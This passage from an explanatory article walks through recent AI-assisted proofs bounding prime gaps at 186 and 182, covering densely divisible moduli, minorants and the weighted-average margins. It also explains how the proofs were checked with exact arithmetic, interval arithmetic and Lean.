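Without the last square, the largest product to evaluate is AB instead of A²:

| Product | Exponent of the largest modulus | Estimate for primes |
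|---|---|---|
| A² | 0.2742997 + 0.2742997 = 0.5485994 | none available |
| AB | 0.2742997 + 0.2499106033 = 0.5242103033 | Zhang's type, if the modulus factors suitably |
| B² | 0.2499106033 + 0.2499106033 = 0.4998212066 | Bombieri–Vinogradov |

Polymath8b, which introduced this step, chose cutoffs that also kept AB within the Bombieri–Vinogradov range. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis 2026) distinguishes such arithmetic tricks for enlarging the support from stronger equidistribution theorems. OpenAI's proof combines the two. The estimates it uses for primes stop at x^0.525, and B² stays in the Bombieri–Vinogradov range only if B's cutoff is below 0.25. That leaves at most 0.275 for A, and the proof uses nearly all of it.

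With 40 shifts, the larger cutoff is essential for kJ/I to reach its target of 1. If the coordinates can sum to at most 1/4, Polymath8b's upper bound limits kJ/I to 0.946 for any function. The bound is proportional to the cutoff, so it rises to 1.038 at 0.2742997. The losses from the discarded square and from the conditions on how the moduli factor must therefore total less than 4%.

### Dense divisibility

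Polymath8a's paper *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (2014) defines dense divisibility. A whole number m is singly Y-densely divisible if, for every U from 1 to Ym, it has a divisor between U/Y and U. In other words, when the divisors of m are listed in increasing order, each is at most Y times the one before.

Higher orders require that the factors can themselves be split. The number m is doubly Y-densely divisible if, for every target U, it has

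- a factorisation m = uv in which v lies between U/Y and U and is singly densely divisible
- another such factorisation, possibly the same one, in which u is singly densely divisible.

It is triply Y-densely divisible if, for every target U, it has factorisations of this kind in which

- u and v are both singly densely divisible
- u is doubly densely divisible
- v is doubly densely divisible.

For example, when Y = 2, the number 6 is singly densely divisible, because its divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each is at most twice the one before. It is not doubly densely divisible, because 3 is not singly densely divisible, and without 3 the list jumps from 2 to 6. The number 12 is doubly but not triply densely divisible, and 24 is triply densely divisible. None of the three is 2-smooth, since they are all multiples of 3.

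Smooth numbers are densely divisible to every order. Multiplying a smooth number's small prime factors together one at a time gives a divisor close to any target size, and both that divisor and its cofactor are smooth, so each can be split the same way.

Most Y-densely divisible numbers are not Y-smooth. In *An extension of smooth numbers*, Sarajian and Weingartner (2025) proved formulas for how common densely divisible numbers are. If Y = x^0.1 and x is large, about 21% of whole numbers up to x are singly Y-densely divisible, at most about 1.2% are triply Y-densely divisible, and only about 3 in 100 billion are Y-smooth.

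The proof's estimates for primes apply to moduli up to x^(1/2 + 2ω) that are Y-densely divisible with Y = x^δ. The permitted values of ω and δ depend on the order:

| Order of dense divisibility | Condition | Moduli can approach |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 108ω + 30δ < 1 | x^0.5185 |
| Double | 280ω + 80δ < 3 | x^0.5214 |
| Triple | 240ω + 80δ < 3 | x^0.5250 |

The largest moduli from AB, near x^0.5242, are beyond the range of the single and double estimates, so they must be triply densely divisible. At that size, δ has to be below 0.0012.

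The triple estimate adapts one that Stadlmann proved in 2025 for smooth moduli. Its proof splits a modulus q into r and q/r and then needs a further divisor of each part. Triple dense divisibility supplies these divisors because it gives a factorisation in which both parts are singly densely divisible. The adaptation takes some work because a divisor of a densely divisible number need not be densely divisible with the same Y. With Y = 2, 24 is triply densely divisible, but its divisor 3 is not singly densely divisible. An appendix to *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* accounts for this loss at each division and obtains the same conditions on ω and δ as in the smooth case.

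The idea of using dense divisibility in the sieve is older. In *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, which proved the bound of 246, Polymath (2014) mentioned that the estimates held for densely divisible moduli but used them only for smooth ones. According to *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, Polymath also suggested using dense divisibility to enlarge the support, but warned that the resulting integrals would be hard to evaluate for k around 50.

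### A test for triple dense divisibility

The definition is awkward to check, since it involves every target and several factorisations. OpenAI's proof uses a simpler test that follows from a theorem of Sarajian and Weingartner. Let Q be a product of distinct primes, and for each prime factor p let Q_{<p} be the product of the prime factors smaller than p. Then Q is triply Y-densely divisible if

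p³ ≤ Y·Q_{<p}

for every prime factor p above Y. The tests for single and double dense divisibility have p and p² in place of p³.

If Y = 10 and Q = 2·3·5·7·11, the only prime factor of Q above 10 is 11, and the product of the smaller ones is 210. Since 11³ = 1,331 is less than 10 × 210 = 2,100, Q passes the test and is triply 10-densely divisible. If 13 replaces 11, the test no longer applies, because 13³ = 2,197 is more than 2,100.

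The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, 2·3·5·7·13 = 2,730 is triply 10-densely divisible, as one can confirm by checking its 32 divisors. Sarajian and Weingartner also showed that in a triply Y-densely divisible number, p never exceeds Y times the cube root of Q_{<p}. For the last prime in this example, that limit is 59.4, so replacing 13 with 61 gives a number that is not triply 10-densely divisible.

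A large prime factor creates gaps in the list of divisors that the smaller prime factors have to fill, and the test checks whether their product is large enough to do so. For the largest prime factor of Q, Q_{<p} equals Q/p, so the test becomes p⁴ ≤ YQ. If Q is near x^0.5242 and Y is x^0.0012, this allows a prime factor of about x^0.131. A smooth modulus with the same Y could have no prime factor above x^0.0012. The estimate is equally strong in both cases, so replacing smoothness with triple dense divisibility enlarges the support without reducing the size of the moduli.

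### Splitting the condition between two divisors

Each modulus in the product AB comes from two lists of divisors, one from A with product D and one from B with product E. Apart from the small factor W, the modulus is Q, the least common multiple of D and E.

The test is a condition on Q, but the sieve has separate supports for A and B, so every permitted D is paired with every permitted E. The proof therefore needs a condition on D alone and a condition on E alone that together guarantee that Q passes the test. Proposition 2.3 provides these conditions and is the central new step.

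The idea is to write p³ as a product f(p)·g(p) and make D responsible for f(p) and E for g(p). The functions f and g can be any nondecreasing functions with values of at least 1 whose product is t³ for every t ≥ 1. Let D_{≥p} be the product of the prime factors of D that are at least p, and define E_{≥p} and Q_{≥p} in the same way. Choose a size X and two limits α and β with αβ ≤ XY. The conditions are:

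- for every prime factor p of D above Y, f(p)·D_{≥p} ≤ α and g(p) ≤ β
- for every prime factor p of E above Y, g(p)·E_{≥p} ≤ β and f(p) ≤ α.

If D and E satisfy these conditions and Q is larger than X, then Q is triply Y-densely divisible. Neither D nor E has to be smooth, and they may share prime factors.

The proof is short. Let p be a prime factor of Q above Y, and suppose that it divides D. The condition on D gives

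f(p)·D_{≥p} ≤ α.

The same kind of bound holds for E, even if p does not divide it. If E has prime factors of size p or more, let q be the smallest of them. Then E_{≥p} = E_{≥q}, and g(p) ≤ g(q) because g never decreases, so the condition on E at q gives

g(p)·E_{≥p} ≤ β.

If E has no such prime factor, E_{≥p} is 1, and the inequality is just g(p) ≤ β, which is part of the condition on D. Multiplying the two bounds gives

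p³·D_{≥p}·E_{≥p} ≤ αβ ≤ XY.

Every prime factor of Q divides D or E, so Q_{≥p} is at most D_{≥p}·E_{≥p}. Therefore p³·Q_{≥p} ≤ XY. Since X is smaller than Q = Q_{<p}·Q_{≥p}, we get p³·Q_{≥p} < Y·Q_{<p}·Q_{≥p}. Dividing by Q_{≥p} gives p³ < Y·Q_{<p}, which is the test. If p divides E instead, the same argument works with D and E swapped.

The freedom to choose f and g matters because D and E have different cutoffs. Suppose X = x^0.522, Y = x^0.001, α = x^0.274 and β = x^0.249, which are close to the values for the largest moduli. The conditions then limit the largest prime factor of each divisor product as follows.

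| Division of p³ | Largest prime factor of D | Largest prime factor of E |
|---|---|---|
| f = p^1.5, g = p^1.5 | x^0.110 | x^0.100 |
| f = p^1.2, g = p^1.8 | x^0.125 | x^0.089 |
| f = p^1.5 until it reaches x^0.143, then constant; g takes the rest | x^0.131 | x^0.098 |

OpenAI's proof uses the division in the last row, with the constant adjusted to each range of moduli. D's share of p³ stops growing for large p, which lets D have a prime factor of about x^0.131, the largest the test allows for a modulus of this size. E loses very little compared with the equal division.

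The proof splits the moduli above √x into bands. In each band it applies the proposition, or its simpler versions for single and double dense divisibility, with a different X and Y. Many divisor products need no such condition, because the modulus stays below √x, the limit of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, whenever D is below about x^0.249 or E is below about x^0.2257. The conditions on factors apply only to an outer layer, as in Stadlmann's two-part support.

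### Recovering part of the discarded square

Discarding (A − B)² loses everything that B misses. The proof recovers a little of it by using the same kind of inequality again. Let R = A − B, and let C be any other sum. Since (R − C)² is never negative,

R² ≥ 2RC − C².

If C is close to R, the right side is nearly as large as R². The proof uses C = B′ − B, where B′ is a second inner sum with a slightly larger cutoff, 0.251 instead of 0.2499. C therefore captures the part of R that lies just outside the range of B.

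The proof doesn't use B′ from the start because the product AB′ has moduli up to x^0.5252997, just beyond x^0.525, where the estimates for primes end. A minorant is easier to estimate, and with the one from Stadlmann's 2025 paper, the proof handles moduli up to x^0.5253. This exceeds the required exponent by 0.0000003.

Write the minorant as P − b, where P is the indicator function of the primes and b is positive only at certain products of five primes. The total of b over the numbers from x to 2x is at most 1/50,000 of the number of primes there. When the minorant replaces P in the product 2RC, an error term 2bRC remains, and this could be negative. For any positive number η,

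2bRC ≥ −ηbR² − bC²/η,

because b(ηR + C)² cannot be negative. It is therefore enough to find upper bounds for the sums of bC² and bR².

The sum of bC² can be estimated because C involves only B and B′. Products of these sums have moduli of at most x^0.502, and estimates exist in that range for both the primes and the minorant. Subtracting one from the other gives the estimate for b.

The sum of bR² involves A², whose moduli are too large for this. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), which explains a later version of the argument, points out that the small average of b is not enough by itself either, since R² might be unusually large at exactly those n where b is non-zero. OpenAI's proof replaces b with a larger but simpler function, 12/5 times the number of pairs of large prime factors whose product is below x^0.40481. The moduli from R² have exponents up to 0.5486,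 and including such a pair adds at most 0.4049, so the total stays below 1. Counting whole numbers is still possible for these moduli, and an upper-bound sieve completes the estimate without any information about the distribution of primes.

Let E_0 be the integral that measures what B misses, and J_+ the part of it that B′ adds back. The upper-bound sieve shows that the sum of bR² corresponds to at most 0.34E_0. That is a crude bound for a function as rare as b, but a small η reduces its effect. With the constants in the proof, the whole step recovers at least

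0.992J_+ − 0.00084E_0.

It is therefore worthwhile if B′ adds back more than about a thousandth of what B misses.

OpenAI's proof uses a minorant in a more limited way than Stadlmann's general method, which replaces the primes with a minorant throughout S_2. In OpenAI's proof, S_2 still counts actual primes, and the proof uses the minorant only to evaluate the part of the discarded square it recovers.

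### The inequality for 40 shifts

Besides the number theory, the proof needs a function F for which the weighted average exceeds 1. The functions in earlier proofs depend only on the sizes of the divisors, but the new conditions depend on their prime factors. A divisor near x^0.06 may be prime, or it may be a product of three primes near x^0.02. Stadlmann's caps treat these cases alike because they depend only on whether a coordinate exceeds δ. The support of OpenAI's F can exclude the prime and keep the product.

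For this purpose, each coordinate of F consists of the total size of a divisor's small prime factors and a list of the sizes of its larger ones, so integrating over a coordinate includes integrating over the ways a divisor of a given size can factor. A prime factor of size x^u has weight du/u, because the sum of 1/p over primes between x^u and x^(u + du) is about du/u. For example, the sum over primes between x^0.02 and x^0.04 is about log 2, or 0.69.

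The exact support is too complicated to integrate over directly, since it combines the conditions from all the bands in 40 such coordinates. The proof therefore works in two stages. It first takes a larger and simpler region, where the only limits are on the total size of the divisors and on their largest prime factor. On this region it uses a step function F that divides the total size into 98,304 equal steps. The weighted average for this F, including the part recovered with the minorant, is greater than

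500,103/500,000 = 1.000206.

This number alone does not prove the theorem, because the simpler region includes points where the equidistribution estimates do not apply. The second stage removes those points and bounds the resulting loss. It sorts violations of the conditions into six classes, by whether they concern A, B or B′ and by the order of dense divisibility involved. It then covers the violating points with 97 pieces and adds up upper bounds for the loss from each. Some points lie in more than one piece, but counting a loss twice only makes the final inequality harder to satisfy.

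The total loss, relative to the integral I that measures S_1, is less than 0.000697. The proof multiplies this by 0.2624989, the factor that converts the integrals for S_2 to the same scale as I. The result is below 0.000183, so the surplus that remains is at least

0.000206 − 0.000183 = 0.000023.

*Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* gives a final margin of more than 0.00002. The weighted average is therefore above 1.00002 primes per shifted 40-tuple, which proves DHL[40,2]. Axiom's margin for 45 shifts was about 0.0011, some fifty times as large. The corrections in OpenAI's proof remove almost nine-tenths of the initial surplus, and an error of three parts in 100,000 in the first ratio could invalidate the inequality.

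## Anthropic's 188 and the bounds that followed

OpenAI's 186 was the lowest prime gap bound for about a day. The UCLA mathematician Romyar Sharifi then prompted GPT-6 Astra to produce a proof of a bound of 182, dated 4 September. Anthropic's 188 is much harder to trace than either of those bounds.

### What is known about 188

Su told Han that Anthropic announced the bound of 188 on 3 September. The statement is second-hand because Su works for OpenAI, but that also makes it more credible, since OpenAI gains nothing by crediting a rival with a result so close to its own. No copy of the announcement is known, nor any paper or code, and no source names the Claude model behind the bound.

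A bound of 188 corresponds to 41 shifts. For that many shifts, Polymath8b's upper limit on kJ/I is 0.952 when the coordinates sum to at most 1/4. For the ratio to reach 1, the divisor products must go beyond x^0.2627, but Stadlmann's stop at x^0.2605. If Anthropic's proof uses the same kind of sieve, its support therefore extends further than hers.

OpenAI's model also reached 188 before improving on it. Su told Han that it first improved 246 to 240 on 15 August and then reached 188 fairly quickly. Phoenix describes a less smooth search, in which the optimisation with 41 shifts stalled at a ratio near 0.997 and the model then tried handling the factorisation conditions asymmetrically. The two accounts are compatible if the stall came early. They suggest that making 41 shifts work took more than fine-tuning, but they don't show how Anthropic's model reached 188.

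### How the proof of 182 extends the proof of 186

In *Prime gaps at most 182*, Sharifi (2026) credits the proof to GPT-6 Astra, "prompted by Romyar Sharifi". The main paper, *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182*, proves DHL[39,2] and applies it to a tuple of 39 numbers from 0 to 182. Two companion papers supply new equidistribution estimates on which the main argument depends.

The plan is the same as for 186, down to the three conditions for densely divisible moduli, and the proof divides p³ between the two lists of divisors in a similar way. The cutoffs for the long sum A and the inner sums B and B′ are different:

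| | Proof of 186 | Proof of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 40 | 39 |
| Cutoff for A | x^0.2742997 | x^0.2758747 |
| Cutoff for B | x^0.2499106 | x^0.2491228 |
| Cutoff for B′ | x^0.2510000 | x^0.2525250 |
| Largest moduli from AB | x^0.5242103 | x^0.5249975 |
| Largest moduli from AB′ | x^0.5252997 | x^0.5283997 |

The larger cutoff for A makes up for most of the loss from using 39 shifts instead of 40. With OpenAI's cutoff, dropping that shift would lower the upper limit on kJ/I from 1.038 to 1.031. The new cutoff raises it to 1.037.

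A larger A increases the moduli in AB, but the estimates for primes still only cover moduli up to x^0.525. The proof therefore uses a slightly smaller B, which keeps AB just within that limit but leaves more of A for B′ to recover. B′ can be larger than before because one of the companion papers proves a stronger estimate for sequences with two factors. With the proof's parameters, that estimate covers moduli up to about x^0.528402, and the moduli in AB′ go up to x^0.5283997.

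### A minorant with a larger error

This estimate requires a factor of at least x^a, where a is 0.41361. Larger moduli require a larger a, which makes the minorant less accurate.

In the minorant P − b, b now equals 24 at products of five distinct primes in which every pair multiplies to less than x^a, and 0 everywhere else. If some pair multiplies to more than x^a, the new estimate can use that pair's product as its factor, so the minorant does not need to subtract anything at that number.

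Few numbers fail this test. Five primes form ten pairs, and each prime belongs to four of them, so for a number near x the exponents of the ten products add up to 4. They average 0.4, so all ten can be below 0.41361 only if the five primes are of similar size, each between about x^0.173 and x^0.218. The total of b is 0.0000933 times the number of primes. The corresponding limit in OpenAI's proof is 0.00002, so the new minorant may be several times less accurate.

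The proof compensates by applying the upper-bound sieve, the crude part of the recovery step, to fewer divisors. In OpenAI's version, the sieve has to bound the error term containing b for everything in A that B misses. The proof of 182 introduces another sum, C, with divisor products up to x^0.2608. The product CB′ has moduli only up to x^0.5133, where estimates exist for both the primes and the minorant, so the proof can evaluate this part of the error accurately. It then needs the sieve only for the part of A outside C's support.

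With J_+ for what B′ adds back, as before, and E_C for the integral over the part of A that C misses, the step recovers at least

0.989J_+ − 0.019E_C.

OpenAI's version subtracts only 0.00084E_0, but E_0 covers everything that B misses, so the new proof pays a higher rate on a smaller quantity.

### The function with 726 coefficients

The "profile" in the paper's title is the function F, which has 39 coordinates. As in the proof of 186, each coordinate records the sizes of a divisor's prime factors as well as its total size. F is a combination of 726 functions with rational coefficients. Each of them combines

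- one of three limits on the largest prime factor, at about x^0.099, x^0.125 and x^0.173
- one of 11 symmetric polynomials in the sizes of the 39 divisors, of degree at most 6
- one of 22 spline functions, which are piecewise cubic functions of the total size.

Since 3 × 11 × 22 = 726, every combination has its own coefficient. The three limits let F take different values for divisors of the same total size, depending on whether they have a large prime factor. The calculation divides the total size into 393,216 steps, four times as many as in the proof of 186.

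The coefficients came from a numerical search, but the proof only has to show that this particular F satisfies the variational inequality.

### The budget for 39 shifts

As in the proof of 186, the calculation begins on a larger and simpler region than the exact support. There, the weighted average exceeds 1 by at least 0.0002766919. The proof then bounds the loss from removing the extra points.

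| What the correction pays for | Upper bound, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Products of the part removed from F with the rest of F | 155.34 |
| Points removed from the inner sums | 26.70 |
| Interaction between the inner and outer removals | 25.97 |
| Remaining cost of the part removed from F | 3.47 |
| Total | 211.48 |

The first row dominates even though the removed part of F contributes less than 0.00003 of I(F), the integral that corresponds to S_1. This is because J(F), which corresponds to S_2, contains the square of an integral of F. If F is the sum of a large part and a small part, that square includes a cross term, which can be much larger than the square of the small part's integral. Removing the small part also removes the cross term.

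Removing part of F also reduces S_1, which helps the inequality. The last row already includes this effect. Without it, the loss from the removed part would be much more than 3.47 millionths.

The upper bounds come from 197 pieces, 60 for the outer sum and 137 for the inner sums. Just 14 of them account for more than half of the total loss. These 14 cover lists of divisors in A with two large prime factors, where the smaller primes may not be able to fill the gaps between divisors.

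Subtracting the corrections gives

0.0002766919 − 0.0002114782 = 0.0000652137.

The unrounded figures leave slightly more than this, so the weighted average is above 1.000065 primes per shifted 39-tuple. This proves DHL[39,2] and H_1 ≤ 182. The margin is about three times OpenAI's margin for 40 shifts. The corrections take 76% of the initial surplus, compared with almost 90% in OpenAI's proof, but an error of one part in 10,000 in the first ratio would still be enough to invalidate the inequality.

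### The bound of 236 and other September papers

The Cryptology ePrint Archive received Song and Yue's preprint on 4 September, the date on Sharifi's manuscript, and approved it on 9 September. The abstract gives the history of the problem up to Stadlmann's bound of 240, then states the new bound of 236 without describing the method. It doesn't mention the bounds of 212 and 186. Both were public by the time the archive received the paper, so 236 improved on Stadlmann's result but was never the record.

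Other mathematicians were working on the problem at the same time. Lewulis reports that a preprint by Hanxin Zhang, concurrent with Stadlmann's, also reached 240. MathWorld lists S. Kintali's *Improved Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, dated 1 September, between Stadlmann's result and Axiom's.

### Larger clusters of primes

Progress in October was mostly on clusters of three or more primes. H_m is the smallest distance that infinitely often separates a prime from the mth prime after it, so H_2 concerns three consecutive primes. Lewulis improved the bounds for m from 2 to 5:

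| | Stadlmann's 2025 bound | Lewulis's bound | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_2 | 396,504 | 31,140 | 12.7-fold |
| H_3 | 24,407,016 | 2,560,022 | 9.5-fold |
| H_4 | 1,391,051,532 | 193,672,056 | 7.2-fold |
| H_5 | 77,510,685,234 | 13,659,045,840 | 5.7-fold |

These improvements come from a better choice of F and use no new information about primes. Lewulis takes F to be a polynomial in the total size divided by the product of 1 + at_i over all the coordinates, where a is a constant. Because of this product form, a Laplace transform reduces an integral over thousands or millions of variables to an integral over one. The method can therefore handle the 607,150,000 shifts needed for H_5, far more than is possible with symmetric polynomials in many variables.

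For pairs, the gain is too small to lower H_1. On the standard support with 54 shifts, Lewulis's function raises the ratio from Polymath8b's 4.00223 to 4.00723, but with 53 shifts it gives 3.99017, below the target of 4. Lowering H_1 requires a larger support.

OpenAI's larger support also helps with clusters. Lewulis notes that an even newer preprint combines an enlarged support with the methods of the 186 proof and obtains H_2 ≤ 20,370. This is early evidence that those methods are useful beyond the problem GPT-6 Astra developed them for.

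### The record in December 2026

The lowest documented bound as of early December 2026 is 182, from Sharifi's *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182*. The result has attracted less notice than 186, and Lewulis discusses several of the September preprints but not this one. Another preprint with a bound below 182 could easily have gone unnoticed if it was posted as quietly.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in work with Claude, as Moon reported in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* (2026). The announcement did not change the prime gap record, because the hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how many primes there are up to x, while the sieve depends on how those primes are distributed among arithmetic progressions.

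Even the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers progressions, would not extend the sieve's basic range. It would limit the error for each modulus to roughly √x, ignoring logarithms, so the errors for all moduli up to Q would add up to roughly Q√x. The large sieve gives the same total, so the moduli would still have to stay below √x. The estimates that go further rely on the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s.

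The next step would be a proof for 38 shifts, which would give a bound of 176. At the cutoff used for 182, going from 39 shifts to 38 would lower the upper limit on kJ/I by about 0.0066, and the surplus for 39 shifts was only 0.00028 before corrections. Polymath8b's limit does not rule out 38 shifts at this cutoff, but a better choice of coefficients alone is unlikely to make up the difference. The proof would probably need estimates for primes that reach larger moduli, or a way to recover more of the discarded square.

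## What the computer checks cover

The weighted average in Axiom's proof of 212 exceeds its target by about 0.1%, and the one in OpenAI's proof of 186 exceeds it by about 0.002%. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds almost every result, so it cannot establish margins this small without some control of the rounding errors. The proofs use three stricter kinds of check. Exact rational arithmetic works with fractions and never rounds. Interval arithmetic rounds, but it keeps a lower and an upper limit that always contain the true value. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, verifies each logical step of a proof. Exact and interval arithmetic can show that a particular number exceeds 4, but checking an argument about infinitely many primes requires a formal proof.

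### Why a rounded number proves nothing

Suppose a theorem requires a number to exceed 4, and a computer rounds fractions to three decimal places. It rounds both 1999/2999 and 401/601 to 0.667, so multiplying either by 6 gives 4.002, although only 6 × 401/601 is actually above 4.

| | 6 × 1999/2999 | 6 × 401/601 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arithmetic | 4.002 | 4.002 |
| Interval arithmetic | between 3.996 and 4.002 | between 4.002 and 4.008 |
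| Exact arithmetic | 11,994/2,999, below 4 | 2,406/601, above 4 |

The interval for 6 × 1999/2999 contains 4, so it doesn't show whether the product is above or below 4. The interval for 6 × 401/601 lies entirely above 4, which proves that the product is greater than 4 even though its exact value remains unknown. Standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits instead of three, but rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, and nobody can tell from the final number alone how many of its digits are correct.

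In a long calculation, the upper and lower limits in interval arithmetic drift apart. The numerical analyst Nick Trefethen describes the usual remedy in *Prime Gaps and Numerical Eigenvalues*, which is to find the answer by ordinary means and then check only that answer rigorously. Polymath8b did this for the bound of 246, which required proving that a certain matrix has an eigenvalue above 4.

A lower bound on the largest eigenvalue is enough for this. For a symmetric matrix A and any non-zero vector v, the ratio vᵀAv/vᵀv is at most the largest eigenvalue. If A has rows (2, 2) and (2, 3), the vector (1, 1) gives 9/2, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 4.5, even though (1, 1) is not an eigenvector. This is why Stadlmann could find her function with approximate arithmetic and use exact arithmetic only to check it.

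OpenAI's proof also uses one-sided bounds in small steps. One step requires log 40 < 3.69, which is equivalent to e^3.69 > 40. The first 12 terms of the series for e^3.69 add up to about 40.03, and the remaining terms are positive, so the inequality holds.

### Axiom's formalisation of 246

A Lean proof begins with the theorem stated in Lean's formal language. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems or stated assumptions. If the theorem has the form "if P, then Q", Lean checks that Q follows from P but not that P is true, so a proof can pass even if P is false.

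In August 2026, Axiom formalised the proof of the bound of 246 in this way. The plan for the work is a blueprint of about 150 pages by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. It is written in ordinary mathematical language but divides the proof much more finely than a research paper would. Each definition introduces one object, and each lemma has one conclusion and only the hypotheses it needs. Every entry lists the entries it uses, which must all come before it.

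One entry, for example, covers only the fact that the sum of the Möbius function μ(d) over all divisors d of a number s is 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise. For s = 6, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Most papers would use this fact without comment. The entry refers to the definition of μ and names the matching Lean theorems.

Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe the division of labour on a project page with the same title. The team first wrote the blueprint, whose list of dependencies gave an order for the formal work. AxiomProver, the company's AI system, then produced the Lean proofs, and the team reviewed the code and organised it into a library called PrimeGapsLib. The page credits 42 people, including eight mathematical contributors. Eight of the 212 paper's nine authors are among the 42.

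The formalisation assumes only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and includes the numerical part, an exact calculation showing that the ratio for 50 shifts exceeds 4.0043. The blueprint also lists the prime number theorem as an external input, but the Lean code does not assume it, probably because the code builds on PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a library by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao.

Kim Morrison, who submitted the 246 theorem to a list of problems on Lean's website, noted that Lean's main mathematics library had no sieve of the Selberg or Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım type. Chen and colleagues therefore had to build the sieve, and they developed one general treatment that gives both Maynard's bound of 600 and Polymath8b's bound of 246.

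Later proofs can reuse much of this material, including admissible tuples, the W-trick, the evaluation of the main terms and the step from a positive sum to two primes. Steps that depend on the shape of the support need new work, because PrimeGapsLib's support limits only the sum of the coordinates, while the proofs of the bounds 240, 212 and 186 also restrict how the divisors factor. The library also has no Zhang-type estimates.

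### Exact fractions in the proof of 212

For 212, Charton and colleagues evaluate the integrals I and J exactly. The function F is a polynomial with 846 rational coefficients. Its support has the same design as Stadlmann's, with a lower threshold δ of 0.0164 and new caps on the coordinates above it. They cut the support of F into pieces according to which coordinates are above the threshold δ, and for J they cut it again according to which condition limits the inner integral. Each piece is a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, and all its corners have rational coordinates.

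A polytope can be divided into simplices, the counterparts of triangles, on which polynomials have simple integrals. Over the triangle with z_1 and z_2 non-negative and z_1 + z_2 ≤ 1, for instance, the integral of z_1^a z_2^b is

a! b! / (a + b + 2)!.

For z_1z_2 this is 1/24. Adding such terms gives I and kJ as fractions, and the calculation shows that kJ − 4I is positive. The paper does not print the 846 coefficients and refers to a separate certificate for them, so repeating the calculation requires that file.

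Another exact calculation shows that the moduli have the divisors that the equidistribution estimates require. The large factors of a modulus can have infinitely many combinations of sizes, so testing individual cases would not be enough, and the proof instead combines inequalities that hold for all of them. For example, if a point of the support has exactly two coordinates above δ, they add up to at most 0.1588 and each is more than 0.0164, so neither can exceed 0.1424.

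The full check has 455 such certificates, one for each combination of five conditions and 91 pairs of factor counts. Where no single grouping of the factors works for all sizes, the check splits the range of sizes and treats each part separately.

An appendix lists the remaining conditions, with the exact difference between the two sides of each. Some take one line to verify. For example, 2 × 19/50 + 3 × 2/5 is 49/25, which is 1/25 below the limit of 2. The smallest positive difference is less than one ten-billionth, but that is enough because exact fractions have no rounding error.

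Exact arithmetic does not rule out a mismatch between a program and the paper it supports. In the draft of 3 September, the proof that describes the support, stretched by a factor of four, gives the caps on large coordinates as 0.62 and 0.68, but the table of parameters lists ten different caps, from 0.6216 to 0.8648. The values in the proof look like remnants of an earlier choice of parameters. The appendix uses the table's values, so its inequalities are unaffected, but a reader still has to confirm that the program used them too.

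A Lean certificate accompanied the draft, but it covers less than the formalisation of 246. It assumes the five equidistribution estimates, a version of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, the decomposition of the primes into simpler sequences, and the variational inequality. Lean mainly checks the sieve argument, the proof that the moduli have suitable divisors, and the deduction of the final bound. People must therefore check the estimates that take the proof beyond √x, using the paper and its sources.

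### The PrimeGaps186 repository

OpenAI published its checks for the bound of 186 in a repository called PrimeGaps186. According to *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, the Lean file PrimeGaps186.lean proves DHL[40,2] from two groups of assumptions, one numerical and one about exponential sums. A program that uses Python-FLINT, a library for exact and interval arithmetic, verifies the numerical bounds. A companion PDF contains the coefficient tables, the interval algorithms and the verification records.

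The program computes a lower and an upper limit for the integral I. It then calculates the initial ratio and the loss from points outside the exact support, using the limits that make the theorem harder to prove. For the ratio, it divides a lower limit for the integrals that measure S_2 by the upper limit for I. For the loss, it divides an upper limit for the numerator by the lower limit for I. The final margin of 0.00002 therefore holds wherever the true values lie between their limits.

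A finite calculation cannot prove the assumptions about exponential sums, because they concern every prime p. One of them bounds a sum over all triples of non-zero remainders x_1, x_2, x_3 on division by p whose product has a given non-zero remainder. Each triple contributes e^(2πi(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/p), a complex number with absolute value 1. There are (p − 1)² triples, but the absolute value of their sum is at most 3p. For p = 101, the 10,000 terms cancel enough that their sum has absolute value at most 303.

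The other assumption bounds a sum of products of two similar but simpler exponential sums. Estimating each factor separately would give a bound of about 4p², but the assumed bound is 8p√p, which is much smaller for large p. Both assumptions are published results that rely on Deligne's proof of the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields.

The Lean proof derives the equidistribution estimates from these bounds. It then combines the estimates with the numerical inequality to prove DHL[40,2], which implies the bound of 186.

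OpenAI's list of assumptions does not include the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so the Lean development must prove it. Axiom's formalisation of the 246 bound assumes that theorem and no other, but it includes its numerical certificate, while OpenAI's relies on a separate program for the numbers.

| | Lean proof for 246 | Lean proof for 212 | Lean proof for 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve argument | proved | proved | proved |
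| Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem | assumed | assumed | proved |
| Estimates for moduli above √x | not needed | assumed | proved from two assumed exponential-sum bounds |
| Variational inequality | proved | assumed, with a separate exact calculation | assumed, with a separate interval calculation |

### Checking the checkers

A proof checker can contain errors. AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet*, a summary of news coverage of Axiom's work on 246, mentions a recent demonstration in which a bug let a false AI-generated proof pass. For 186, OpenAI also ran Nanoda, a separately written kernel, so a false step would have to get past both programs.

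OpenAI used another tool, Comparator, to confirm that the file proves the theorem it is supposed to prove. The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes it as a judge for Lean proofs that can run Nanoda alongside the built-in kernel. Comparator checks a proof against a formal statement that someone supplies, but it cannot determine whether that statement expresses the intended mathematics. A person has to check that, and also that the numerical bounds assumed in Lean are the ones the Python program verifies, since the two files are separate.

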